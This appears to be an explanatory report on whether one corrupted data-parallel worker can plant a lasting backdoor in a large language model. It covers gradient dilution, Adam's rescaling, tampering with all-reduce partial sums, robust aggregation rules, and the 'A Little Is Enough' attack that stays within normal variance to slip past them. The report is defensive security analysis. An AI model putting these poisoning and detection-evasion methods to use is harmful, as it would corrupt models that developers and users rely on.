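# Can one data-parallel worker among thousands implant a lasting backdoor?

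## What one worker contributes to a data-parallel training run

Data-parallel training is the usual way to train a large neural network on many machines. Copies of the model each process a different part of the data and pool their results at every step so that they stay identical. A worker is one copy together with its share of the data. Training runs for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have anywhere from a handful of workers to a thousand or more.

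Every worker's results go into the finished model, so an intruder or malicious employee who controls a single worker could make it report false results to try to give the model a hidden behavior. Whether this works against a thousand honest workers, and whether the behavior lasts until training ends, depends first on how far one worker can move the model in one step.

### One training step

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a text, and the loss measures how wrong those predictions are. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so moving the parameters a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. A long run repeats this process hundreds of thousands of times on fresh text.

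In data parallelism, the training software splits each step's batch of texts into N parts, one per worker. Each worker has a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its part of the batch. The workers then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so copies that started identical stay identical. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives an example with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this work). Each processes 32 sequences, or 65,536 tokens, for a total batch of 524,288 tokens. The workers exchange gradients only once per step, but each worker's gradient is about as large as the model.

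The steps are synchronous, so each worker waits for all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, notes that one failed GPU may force a restart of the entire job. The ordinary procedure has no provision for leaving a worker out. This helps an attacker, because a corrupted worker that keeps pace contributes to every step.

### Dilution

Write g₁ for the gradient of worker 1, g₂ for that of worker 2, and so on. If the parts of the batch are equal in size, the average is

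g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

If one worker adds a change d to its gradient before sending it, the sum grows by d and the average becomes g + d/N. The average therefore includes 1 percent of the change with 100 workers, 0.1 percent with 1,000, and 0.01 percent with 10,000.

Whether such a fraction is negligible depends on how it compares with the random variation in the averaged gradient. Honest gradients differ because each worker sees different text, with standard deviation σ on a given parameter. Averaging N independent gradients shrinks the attacker's change from d to d/N, but shrinks the random variation only to σ/√N. The table assumes a modest change, d = σ, which on its own would look like an ordinary honest deviation.

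| Workers (N) | Part of d that reaches the average | Resulting shift, relative to the scatter of the average | Steps until a constant shift equals the accumulated scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 |

The last column adds up the effects over all T steps. A shift that always points the same way grows in proportion to T, reaching Tσ/N. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of T, reaching σ√(T/N). The two are equal when T = N. Meta planned the learning-rate schedule of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, over 1,200,000 steps, far more than one worker among thousands would need to reach that point.

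This simplified calculation leaves out two effects. First, once the parameters have moved, the honest gradients change too, and they counteract the move if it made the model worse on ordinary text. Second, the optimizer, the rule that turns the average gradient into a step, can change how much one worker's contribution counts. AdamW, which Meta used for Llama 3, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so where honest gradients are close to zero, a malicious worker's small contribution can count for more than 1/N suggests.

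The formula does not limit d, so a worker can move the average by v by sending a change d of N times v, as long as the run does not reject a gradient of that size.

Hardware faults give an idea of how large d is when no one intends it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced wrong results without any error message. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine training the same model and compared the gradients step by step. The worst error on any machine was 5.1 percent of the length of the correct gradient, and twelve of the fifteen stayed below 2 percent. These machines trained without averaging; as one worker among 1,000, the worst of them would have shifted the average by about 0.005 percent of the length of a single worker's gradient. When the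 researchers let the errors accumulate, however, the parameters on faulty machines could drift away from those on healthy ones while the pretraining loss stayed similar, so the loss curve is a poor way to detect small, persistent errors. Hardware errors are not directed at any goal, though, and the drift they cause is very different from a behavior an attacker has chosen.

### Chips and workers

N in the formula is the number of workers, but the figure usually reported for a training run is the number of chips. The two can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split each worker's copy of the model across chips using tensor parallelism, where several chips share the work of one layer, and pipeline parallelism, where successive layers sit on different chips. The total number of chips is the number of copies times the number of chips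 per layer times the number of pipeline stages. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) gives an example with 32 GPUs. Each copy has four pipeline stages of four GPUs, so the 32 GPUs hold two copies and N is 2.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. It split each layer across 8 GPUs and divided the layers into 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Each copy was one data-parallel worker, so the run had 128 workers on 16,384 GPUs and 64 when it used 8,192. With 128 workers, each processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step and contributed 0.78 percent of the averaged gradient.

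Each worker's share of the average rose sharply late in the run. To teach the model to handle long documents, Meta moved in stages to sequences of up to 131,072 tokens and split each of the longest sequences over 16 groups of GPUs, a method called context parallelism. One copy of the model then took up 2,048 GPUs, so the same 16,384 GPUs held only eight workers, each contributing an eighth of the average. A corrupted worker's updates would have been diluted far less during that phase, and fewer honest steps would have followed them.

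A newer run had a similar number of workers on far fewer chips. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), pretraining began on 1,024 GPUs and grew to 1,536, with 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, which gives 64 workers at first and 96 later.

Larger values of N occur mostly where engineers use sharded data parallelism. A group of chips splits one copy of the parameters among its members, and each chip fetches the missing pieces just before it needs them. Every chip still processes its own text, so a single chip can be a worker. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model this way on 1,024 devices, which allows as many as 1,024 workers. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed test at NVIDIA on 12,288 GPUs, with one sequence on each.

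In that last setup, N depends on which gradient is corrupted. Each chip processes 1/12,288 of the data, so by that measure there are 12,288 workers. But the chips store the parameters in groups, and each group adds up its gradients before the groups combine theirs. For the layers that process every token, 64 chips hold one copy of the parameters, so there are 192 copies. Falsifying only the gradient that one chip computed for those layers corrupts 1/12,288 of the average, while falsifying the group's subtotal for the piece that this chip stores corrupts 1/192 of the average for that piece. Most of this model's parameters, however, are in its experts, sub-networks of which each token uses only a few. One copy of the experts takes up 512 chips, so there are only 24 copies, and a falsified subtotal there would count for about 1/24.

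A thousand workers is therefore high for a documented run, and a run on many thousands of chips may have a hundred workers or fewer. But a worker made up of 128 chips is harder to take over. With eight GPUs per server, as in Meta's cluster, it occupies sixteen servers, and an intruder on one chip controls only part of the worker's gradient.

### What a lasting backdoor is

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might answer questions normally but reply in French whenever a question contains the trigger word "periwinkle". Ordinary tests would probably miss this backdoor because few test questions contain that word.

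The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. If a tester puts "periwinkle" into 200 English questions and gets 150 replies in French, the rate is 75 percent. The rate is hard to interpret without the counting rule, because a tester who counts any reply with one French sentence will report a higher rate than one who requires the whole reply to be in French. The tester also needs to compare it with the rate on untriggered questions, because a model that answers everything in French is faulty but has no backdoor.

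"Lasting" can mean that the backdoor survives later training steps on clean data, and its durability is how long it survives. Clean text seldom contains the trigger, so training on it does little to directly discourage French answers. But it can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, by changing parameters that the backdoor shares with other behavior. How many clean steps the backdoor must survive depends on when the corruption stops. There are none if the attacker stays until the final step, but if an attacker had held a worker for only the first tenth of Meta's planned 1,200,000 steps, the backdoor would have had to survive more than a million.

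"Lasting" can also mean that the backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3 went through several rounds of post-training. Each round began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies and took 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models. Next came direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

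More recent sequences of post-training stages are longer. The smaller model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, had ordinary SFT and then up to 4,200 steps of SFT with long documents mixed in. It then had 480 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass automatic checks, and finally preference training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first uses SFT and reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate all the experts.

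Post-training has far fewer steps than pretraining, but it directly changes how the model replies to requests, which is where the French answers would appear. A backdoor could therefore survive a long stretch of pretraining but not post-training, or the reverse.

### The attacker

The rest of this report assumes that an attacker controls one worker for some or all of the run, that the other workers are honest, and that nobody recomputes the corrupted worker's gradients. Recomputation is possible in principle, and Ma and colleagues did it for their faulty machines, using software that gives exactly the same result on any two healthy machines. Doing it for every worker at every step would roughly double the computation in the run. The cloud provider in their study could test a machine only while no customer was using it, and some of the faulty machines had passed their checks and then become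 faulty after use in training. In a large run, months can pass before anyone tests a given machine again.

We also assume that the attacker falsifies only gradients. In many sharded runs, each chip also updates its own slice of the parameters, and an attacker who rewrote that slice directly would bypass the averaging, no matter how many workers there were.

Within these limits, the strongest attacker can make the worker send any vector, of any size. Researchers call this a Byzantine worker, and a 2017 proof shows that a single one can fully control a plain average. Theoretical work often assumes that such a worker also has extra knowledge. *Bant*, a defense by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, assumes that Byzantine workers can see what all the others compute. This gives the attacker more information than it would have in an ordinary data-parallel run, where a worker can work out the average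 gradients from past steps but does not normally see the others' individual gradients before it sends its own.

An attacker who expects outlier checks must keep d within the spread of the honest gradients, so the dilution in the table applies in full.

The most limited attacker can replace the worker's training data but not change its software. The worker then computes a correct gradient on bad text. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this data poisoning from attacks on the gradient itself, while noting that poisoned data also produces a malicious gradient. Data poisoning restricts the attacker to gradients that some text could produce. However, it would pass the check assumed to be absent above, since anyone who recomputed the gradient from the same text would get the same result.

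An attacker who can send any vector can also send a disguised one, or the one a poisoned batch would produce. A backdoor that works with poisoned data alone would therefore work for the less constrained attackers too. An attack that needs an enormous vector is weak evidence about what a worker could do while passing for honest.

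## One worker against a plain average: the 2017 proof and its limits

If a training run accepts vectors of any size, an attacker with one worker can set the average to any value, however many honest workers there are. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this with a few lines of algebra. Real runs differ from the proof's setting, and some of the differences help the attacker.

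### The proof

Suppose the attacker wants the average to equal a vector U. The honest workers send g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_(N−1), and the corrupted worker sends

N·U − (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_(N−1))

The honest gradients cancel in the total, leaving N·U, and dividing by N gives U. For example, with four workers and one parameter, the honest workers send 2, 3 and 4, and the attacker wants an average of −5. The corrupted worker sends 4 × (−5) − (2 + 3 + 4) = −29, so the total is −20 and the average is −5.

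Weighting workers unequally does not stop the attack, because the attacker can divide by the corrupted worker's weight. The proof therefore covers every rule that multiplies each gradient by a fixed nonzero number and adds the results (a linear combination). A weight of zero would block the attacker, but setting it requires already knowing which worker is corrupt.

Blanchard and colleagues concluded that one worker can stop a model from learning. Implanting a backdoor requires more precise changes to the parameters, but in theory control of the average is enough for that too. In plain gradient descent, a step moves the parameters from x to x − γU, where γ is the learning rate and U is the average. An attacker who already had a backdoored version of the model, with parameters x*, could make U equal to (x − x*)/γ, and the next step would replace the model with the backdoored one. Attacks on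 federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data, use scaled-up updates in a similar way.

### What the attacker needs

The formula contains the sum of the other workers' gradients. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this sum, but in an ordinary run it is hard to get in time. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) omitted two attacks that depend on such knowledge from their tests on several machines, because the attackers would have needed an extra round of averaging at every step, which is hard to do efficiently.

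However, the attacker needs to know the sum of the honest gradients only to cancel them. Someone planting a backdoor has little reason to do that, because engineers would notice a model that had stopped learning. The corrupted worker can instead add N times the desired shift to its own honest gradient, which doesn't require knowing the other workers' gradients.

A large vector is harder to avoid. With 1,000 workers, one worker must send a vector 1,000 times as long as the honest mean to shift the average by the length of that mean. The vector may stand out less than that number suggests, because a single worker's gradient contains much more random variation than the average does. If the random part were 30 times as long as the mean, the malicious vector would be about 33 times as long as the other workers' gradients, which is still easy to see for anyone who looks at the workers separately.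 Gorbunov and colleagues multiplied some of their malicious gradients by 1,000 and remarked that, in practice, such attacks would be detected immediately because the vectors are so long.

### Clipping

Many training runs use gradient clipping to reduce the damage from unusually large gradients. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit without changing its direction. How much this hinders an attacker depends on whether the software clips before or after averaging.

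In this example, there are 1,000 workers, the honest mean has length 1, the clipping limit is 1, and the malicious vector is at right angles to the honest mean. The table shows what happens if the software averages first and then clips.

| Length of malicious vector | Length of average before clipping | Attacker's part of clipped update | Honest part of clipped update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.004 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
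| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 10.05 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the malicious vector adds 10 to the average in the attacker's direction. Clipping divides the whole update by 10.05, so its length is again 1. But the update now points almost entirely in the attacker's direction, and the honest part has shrunk to about a tenth of its size. Clipping after averaging therefore limits how far the model moves in one step but lets the attacker control the direction.

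This attack would be easy to notice in a run that logs the update's length before clipping, because that length jumps about tenfold. The attack in the first row would be much harder to spot. The attacker contributes a tenth of the update's length, but the logged length rises by only 0.4 percent because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The malicious vector is still 100 times as long as the honest mean, so logging each worker's vector length could expose the attack even though logging the length of the average would not.

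Clipping each worker's gradient before averaging works much better. If each gradient is limited to length C, one worker can contribute at most C/N to the average. With C = 1, the vector of length 10,000 shrinks to 1 and adds 0.001. In practice C has to be larger, so that most honest gradients stay unchanged. If individual gradients typically have length 30, a limit of 30 lets one worker contribute 0.03, or 3 percent of the honest mean.

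Gorbunov and colleagues used a variant called CenteredClip, which limits each vector's distance from a central estimate instead of its length. With a limit of τ, b malicious workers among n can shift the result by at most τ·b/n. Because an attacker can push the same way at every step, the researchers added random checks. At each step, one or more workers recompute another worker's gradient instead of computing their own.

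With one such check per step, a run with 1,000 workers would use about 0.1 percent of its computation for checking. A worker that cheated at every step would be caught after about 1,000 steps on average. A public random number determines which texts each worker draws from a shared dataset, so a worker that secretly swapped its text would also fail the check. The researchers trained an image classifier on 16 machines, seven of them malicious. With two checks per step and the stricter of two clipping limits, training recovered from every attack they tried. Even occasional checks make a run much harder to attack.

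### Adam's rescaling

The limit of C/N applies to the average, but the optimizer still has to turn the average into a step. Adam, the basis of the AdamW optimizer that Meta used for Llama 3, moves each parameter by

α · m / √v

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. As *Adam* (2014) points out, multiplying all gradients by a constant c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the constant cancels.

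Averaging over N workers also multiplies the corrupted worker's gradient by a constant, 1/N. Suppose the honest workers send zero for some parameter while the corrupted worker sends the same positive value d at every step. The averaged gradient is d/N, so Adam's m and √v both equal d/N. Their ratio is 1, and the parameter moves by the full learning rate α whether there are ten workers or a million. Clipping does not prevent this if it shrinks the malicious entry by the same factor at every step.

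Honest gradients are rarely all zero. If they average zero but vary with standard deviation σ, the averaged gradient has a variance of about σ²/N. Then v is about (d/N)² + σ²/N, and the typical step, as a share of α, is

1 / √(1 + N·σ²/d²)

With 1,000 workers, this gives 95 percent when σ is d/100, 30 percent when σ is d/10, and 3.2 percent when σ equals d. The factor 1/N therefore cancels fully only when σ is far below d/√N. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes the same effect in general terms, with Adam's effective step shrinking when noise dominates the signal.

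Some parameters do have this little honest activity. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and a worker whose text lacks a token usually sends zeros for that token's list at the input. Moving a few of these parameters does not by itself create a backdoor, because the rest of the model has to respond to them in the way the attacker wants.

Adam also hinders the attacker in two ways. First, the usual formula adds a small constant to √v to avoid division by zero, so a contribution far below that constant does shrink as N grows. Second, Adam limits how far each parameter moves per step. The limit is normally about α, and with the original default settings even a sudden spike moves a parameter by at most about 3.2α. Replacing the whole model in one step, which works in theory for plain gradient descent, therefore fails under Adam unless the two models are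 already very close. The attacker can still control the direction of the average, but needs many steps to reach the replacement model.

Much of the theory of Byzantine workers leaves this out. Molodtsov and colleagues note that it is often limited to methods like plain gradient descent, although Adam is widely used. Newer optimizers may raise the same issue. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) studies Muon, which takes the running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and gives all the directions in it roughly equal strength. This could amplify a weak malicious contribution in a direction where honest gradients are close to zero, though noise in the honest gradients would limit the effect here too.

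### Partial sums in all-reduce

So far the corrupted worker has falsified only its own gradient. But according to Gorbunov and colleagues, most distributed training systems have no central server that collects the gradients. The workers average the gradients themselves through a procedure called all-reduce, in which each worker handles numbers that include the others' contributions.

In the common ring version of all-reduce, every worker passes data to one neighbor. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three workers each split their gradient into three pieces.

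| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 5 | 2 | −10 |
| Worker 2 | 8 | −4 | 7 |
| Worker 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 1 | 5 |

For piece 2, worker 2 sends −4 to worker 3, which adds its own 3 and sends −1 to worker 1. Worker 1 adds its own 2 to get the total, 1. The other two pieces travel the same way but start at different workers, so each worker finishes one piece. The totals then go around the ring until every worker has all of them, and each worker divides them by N.

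If worker 1 is corrupt, it can report any number as the total of piece 2, and all three copies of the model will use that number. The 2017 proof requires the attacker to know the sum of the other workers' contributions, which worker 1 has just received. The false total can be of ordinary size. In a ring of 1,000 workers training a model with 405 billion parameters, one worker would finish the totals for about 405 million parameters.

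The other pieces are also exposed. Halfway around a ring of 1,000, the partial sum already contains about 500 gradients, and a worker could replace it with a different vector of the same length. The next worker receives only the partial sum and has little to compare it with. A worker's position differs from piece to piece, so on average about half of the total passes through it. Altering finished totals as they circulate would be worse for the attacker, because some workers would receive the false total and others the true one, and their copies of the model would drift apart.

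Gorbunov and colleagues analyze this kind of tampering in another version of all-reduce, called butterfly, in which each worker collects one slice of the gradient from everyone and averages it. A malicious worker can change the slice it averages by more than it could by submitting a false gradient, but it cannot change the other slices this way. Their scheme includes tests that expose false results. Fang and colleagues assume that workers carry out the ring steps faithfully, so their defense covers only gradients falsified before those steps begin.

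Tampering with partial sums requires control of the worker's communication software. An attacker who can only replace training texts cannot do it, so their contribution is still diluted by the full factor of N.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

No linear combination withstands a Byzantine worker, so researchers have looked for other aggregation rules, the formulas that turn the workers' gradients into one update. The table applies five rules to a single parameter for which five workers send the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000.

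| Rule | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add up all values and divide by N | 202 |
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, take the middle value | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drop a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and average the rest (here, one at each end) | 3 |
| Krum | Score each worker's whole vector by the sum of its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbors, where f is the assumed number of malicious workers, and use the vector with the lowest score | 2 |
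| MultiKrum | Average the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores (here, four) | 2.5 |

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in the same paper as the proof. They first considered a simpler rule that picks the vector closest to all the others. It withstands one malicious worker but not two, because one of them can send an enormous vector that drags the center of the group toward the other. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant vectors. But Krum uses one worker's gradient and discards the rest, so the update is as noisy as if that worker had trained alone.

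With 1,000 workers and one attacker, Krum's original guarantee also requires the random noise in a single honest gradient to be smaller than about 1/45 of the true gradient's length. Where the noise is larger, as it will be near any point where the loss is almost flat, attackers can use it to bias which gradient Krum selects.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analyzed the median and the trimmed mean. They proved that, for a simple class of losses with a single minimum, every algorithm has an error proportional to the share of malicious workers, on top of the ordinary sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√N. The trimmed mean matches this limit up to constants and logarithmic factors. With one malicious worker among 1,000, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.032, so the unavoidable damage is about 3 percent of the ordinary error. Neural networks do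 not have such simple losses, and even a small error can matter if it always points the same way.

Practitioners generally preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles and colleagues supplied one in 2026. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean by the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that mean, and look for the largest value this ratio can take. For 1,000 workers, one of them an attacker, and with MultiKrum averaging 999 vectors, their formulas put that value between 0.004 and 1.09.

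Taking square roots shows that the attacker can shift the result by at least 6 percent and at most 105 percent of the typical distance between an honest gradient and the mean. Ordinary sampling error in an average of 1,000 gradients is about 3 percent of that distance. The proof therefore rules out unlimited control but not a shift many times larger than the sampling error. For Krum, the corresponding range for the shift is roughly 100 to 240 percent.

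In experiments, these rules stop some attacks but not others. Fang and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and measured the attack success rate, normally the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. On pictures of clothing, the rate was 94 percent with a plain average, 10 percent with the trimmed mean, 6 percent with the median and 3 percent with Krum. On a dataset of color photographs, the rate was 89 percent with the plain average and 36 percent with the median.

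Attacks designed for a particular aggregation rule do better. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 11 to 75 percent. These attackers controlled several workers and aimed only to make the model inaccurate. A single worker can also keep its changes within the normal variance of honest gradients, so such rules remove little.

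Large-model training probably uses none of these rules. Gorbunov and colleagues and Molodtsov and colleagues both describe averaging as the standard method, but neither checked how individual large language models were trained. The volume of data transfer is a likely reason. Krum compares the workers' whole gradients, but a ring never gathers them in one place. For the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, a server would have to receive 810 terabytes per step from 1,000 workers, while each worker in a ring sends about 1.6 terabytes. The median and the trimmed mean are easier to distribute, since each worker could collect and combine one slice of everyone's gradient, as Gorbunov and colleagues do with CenteredClip. Even so, the language model on which Malinovsky and colleagues tested robust aggregation in 2026 had only 38 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth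 as many as that Llama model.

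## "A Little Is Enough": perturbations that stay within normal variance

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all protect a run by ignoring values far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that corrupted workers can get past such rules by changing many parameters slightly at every step, while staying within the normal variance of the honest workers. The attack planted backdoors in small image classifiers when about a quarter of the workers were corrupted. A lone worker among a thousand gains little from it unless the run uses Krum.

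### How far a value can move unnoticed

The attack treats each parameter separately. Baruch and colleagues assume that the honest workers' values for a parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The corrupted workers first compute honest results and use them to estimate μ and σ. They don't need to see other workers' results, as long as their data resembles everyone else's. In this setup each worker returns updated parameters instead of a gradient, which makes no difference to the argument.

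A lone worker computes only one gradient per step, which isn't enough to estimate the spread between workers' gradients. But a worker with 16 sequences, as in the main phase of Llama 3, could compute a separate gradient for each sequence and divide the standard deviation of those gradients by four, the square root of 16, to estimate that spread.

The corrupted workers then all send the same value, μ + zσ. To choose z, Baruch and colleagues ask how far out that value can be and still end up as the median. If m of the n workers are corrupt, the attackers are short of a majority by

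s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

where the brackets mean rounding down. They need s honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than their own. The largest usable z, called z-max, is the largest z for which

φ(z) < (n − s) / n

where φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupted, so s is 26 − 24 = 2. The fraction is 48/50, or 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives a z-max of 1.75. If two honest workers' values lie beyond that point, they and the 24 corrupted values make up 26 of the 50, so the attackers' value is the median.

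This version of the formula sets z-max slightly too high because it counts all 50 workers as candidates for lying further out, when only the 26 honest ones can. On average, about one of those 26 would lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and the attackers need two. In the reviews NeurIPS published with *A Little Is Enough* (2019), one reviewer wrote the fraction as (n − m − s)/(n − m), which counts only honest workers. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) credits Baruch and colleagues with the same corrected form. The correction lowers z-max in the example to about 1.43.

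Some later papers did not use the formula to choose z. *FedSECA* (2024) picked a value slightly above 1 by trial, because its experiments had few participants and a z computed from their number proved ineffective.

### From a shift to a backdoor

Pushing every parameter up by zσ makes a model less accurate but gives it no particular behavior. To plant a backdoor, the attackers look for the point within the allowed range that comes closest to producing the behavior they want. They start from the estimated average model and train it on triggered examples with the labels of their choice, using a loss with two parts:

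α · (backdoor loss) + (1 − α) · (sum over all parameters of (change / zσ)²)

The first part of the loss falls as the model learns the backdoor. The second part penalizes leaving the allowed range. A parameter that moves half of its limit adds 0.25 to the sum, while one that moves twice its limit adds 4. Training therefore puts most of the change into parameters on which honest workers disagree, because their σ is large and the same movement adds less to the penalty. At the end, the attackers move any value that is still out of range to the nearest limit, and every corrupted worker sends the result.

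Each parameter of a malicious vector looks normal on its own, but the vector as a whole is unusually close to the mean. An honest vector differs from the mean by about σ in a typical parameter. With z = 0.2, a malicious one differs by at most 0.2σ, so it is no more than a fifth as far from the mean. A rule that penalizes only distance from the mean therefore favors the malicious vector. The corrupted workers also send identical vectors, which a direct comparison would reveal.

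### The backdoor experiments

Baruch and colleagues used 51 workers, 12 of them corrupt, and set both z and α to 0.2. They trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the upper-left corner, and the attackers wanted the model to put any image with the square in class 0. In each round they trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images with the square added. The attack success rate is the share of other images with the square that the finished model put in class 0.

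The table lists that rate and the accuracy on ordinary images, both in percent. Bulyan, the fourth rule, repeatedly applies Krum to select a group of workers, then takes a trimmed mean of that group.

| Aggregation rule | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | – | – | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| Plain average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
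| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

The plain average, which has no defense, resisted the backdoor best. With ten classes, a clean model could produce about 7.3 percent by accident, so the CIFAR-10 model had no working backdoor. The robust rules did worse because they discarded updates from honest workers. For each parameter, the trimmed mean in this test kept the 27 values nearest the median. The 12 malicious values were all close enough to the center to be kept, so they made up 44 percent of the result, compared with 24 percent in the plain average.

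*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports a similar reversal for a weaker attacker, a worker that computes its gradients correctly but on wrongly labeled data. It finds that robust rules are too conservative for such attacks when data differ across workers.

Plain averaging did not always resist the attack, however. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the attack's success rate under plain averaging rose to 100 percent, while the model's accuracy on ordinary images was 95.6 percent. The robust rules lost more accuracy in that test. Plain averaging also gave no visible protection against a narrower backdoor, meant to make the model mislabel one particular training image. The model gave the wrong label more than 95 percent of the time during training, and the researchers describe the results as similar under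 all the rules.

Twelve of 51 workers can move the average by 0.047σ when z is 0.2 and by 0.24σ when z is 1. For one worker among 1,000 to move it as far, z would have to be 47 or 235. Both values are far outside the normal variance, so these experiments provide little evidence that a lone attacker could succeed while staying hidden.

The tests were also small. One NeurIPS reviewer called them oversimplified, and another noted that the evaluation did not make clear whether the 12 attackers had used only their own data. According to its published abstract, the final version of *A little is enough* (2019) added CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the backdoor did reduce accuracy on ordinary images in that dataset.

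### The formula for one worker among 1,000

With n = 1,000 and m = 1, the attacker needs s = 501 − 1 = 500 more workers for a majority. The original fraction is 500/1,000, or one half, so z-max is 0. The corrected fraction is 499/999, which puts z-max just below 0. The attacker needs about half of the honest workers to lie further out than its own value, so that value has to be at the center. Under the argument about capturing the median, a lone worker therefore cannot shift its value away from the center.

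Attackers have room to perturb the update only when they control many workers. By the corrected formula, they need about 139 of the 1,000 workers for a z of 0.2, the value used in the main backdoor experiments, and about 407 for a z of 1.

Still, an attack can do damage without meeting the formula's condition. For 12 corrupted workers among 51, z-max is 0.60 by the original formula and 0.36 by the corrected one. The main backdoor experiments used z = 0.2, below both limits, but another backdoor test on MNIST used z = 1, above both. In separate tests, Baruch and colleagues sabotaged the MNIST model with z = 1.5, and accuracy fell under every robust rule. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that with z = 1.5 and 30 percent of workers corrupt, the trimmed mean and Krum lost much of their accuracy on MNIST, while the paper's own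 method did not.

A lone worker can also shift the median slightly without controlling it. Near the center of a normal distribution, adjacent values in a sample of 1,000 are about 0.0025σ apart. One extra value on the high side moves the median by half that gap, or about 0.00125σ, however large the value is. In a plain average, a hidden worker with z = 1 shifts the result by 0.001σ. Switching to the median would stop the enormous vectors of the 2017 proof, but it would make almost no difference against an attacker who stays within normal variance.

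### Krum can select a single sender

Krum is the exception because it uses one worker's vector as the whole update, so an attacker's vector is not diluted if Krum selects it. "A Little Is Enough" points out that a few corrupted workers are enough to estimate μ and σ, and only one of them has to send the malicious vector.

A malicious vector can be closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other. Suppose the model has d parameters and, for simplicity, the same σ for all of them. Two honest vectors both contain random noise, so the squared distance between them averages 2dσ². A malicious vector at μ + zσ has no noise, so its squared distance from an honest vector averages (1 + z²)dσ². For z = 0.2 that is 1.04dσ², about half the average between two honest vectors. Krum selects the vector with the smallest distances to its neighbors, which is likely to be the malicious one for any z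 below 1.

The lone worker has difficulty estimating μ. If it averages k independent gradients, the error in its estimate adds dσ²/k to the squared distance. With k = 1, the malicious vector is slightly farther from an honest gradient than another honest gradient would be. With k = 4 and z = 0.2, the total is 1.29dσ², well below the 2dσ² between two honest gradients. To reach k = 4, the worker would have to process four times its normal amount of text in each step or reuse information from earlier steps.

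In the sabotage tests on CIFAR-10 with z = 1, Krum lost 33 percent of its accuracy when 5 percent of the workers (two or three of 51) were corrupt. Adding honest workers does not fix this. Bareilles and colleagues proved a lower limit on Krum's worst-case error that is nearly the same for one attacker among 10,000 workers as for one among 1,000. In both cases, the limit is about the typical distance between an honest gradient and the mean. MultiKrum averages many vectors, so additional honest workers do dilute the attacker's influence.

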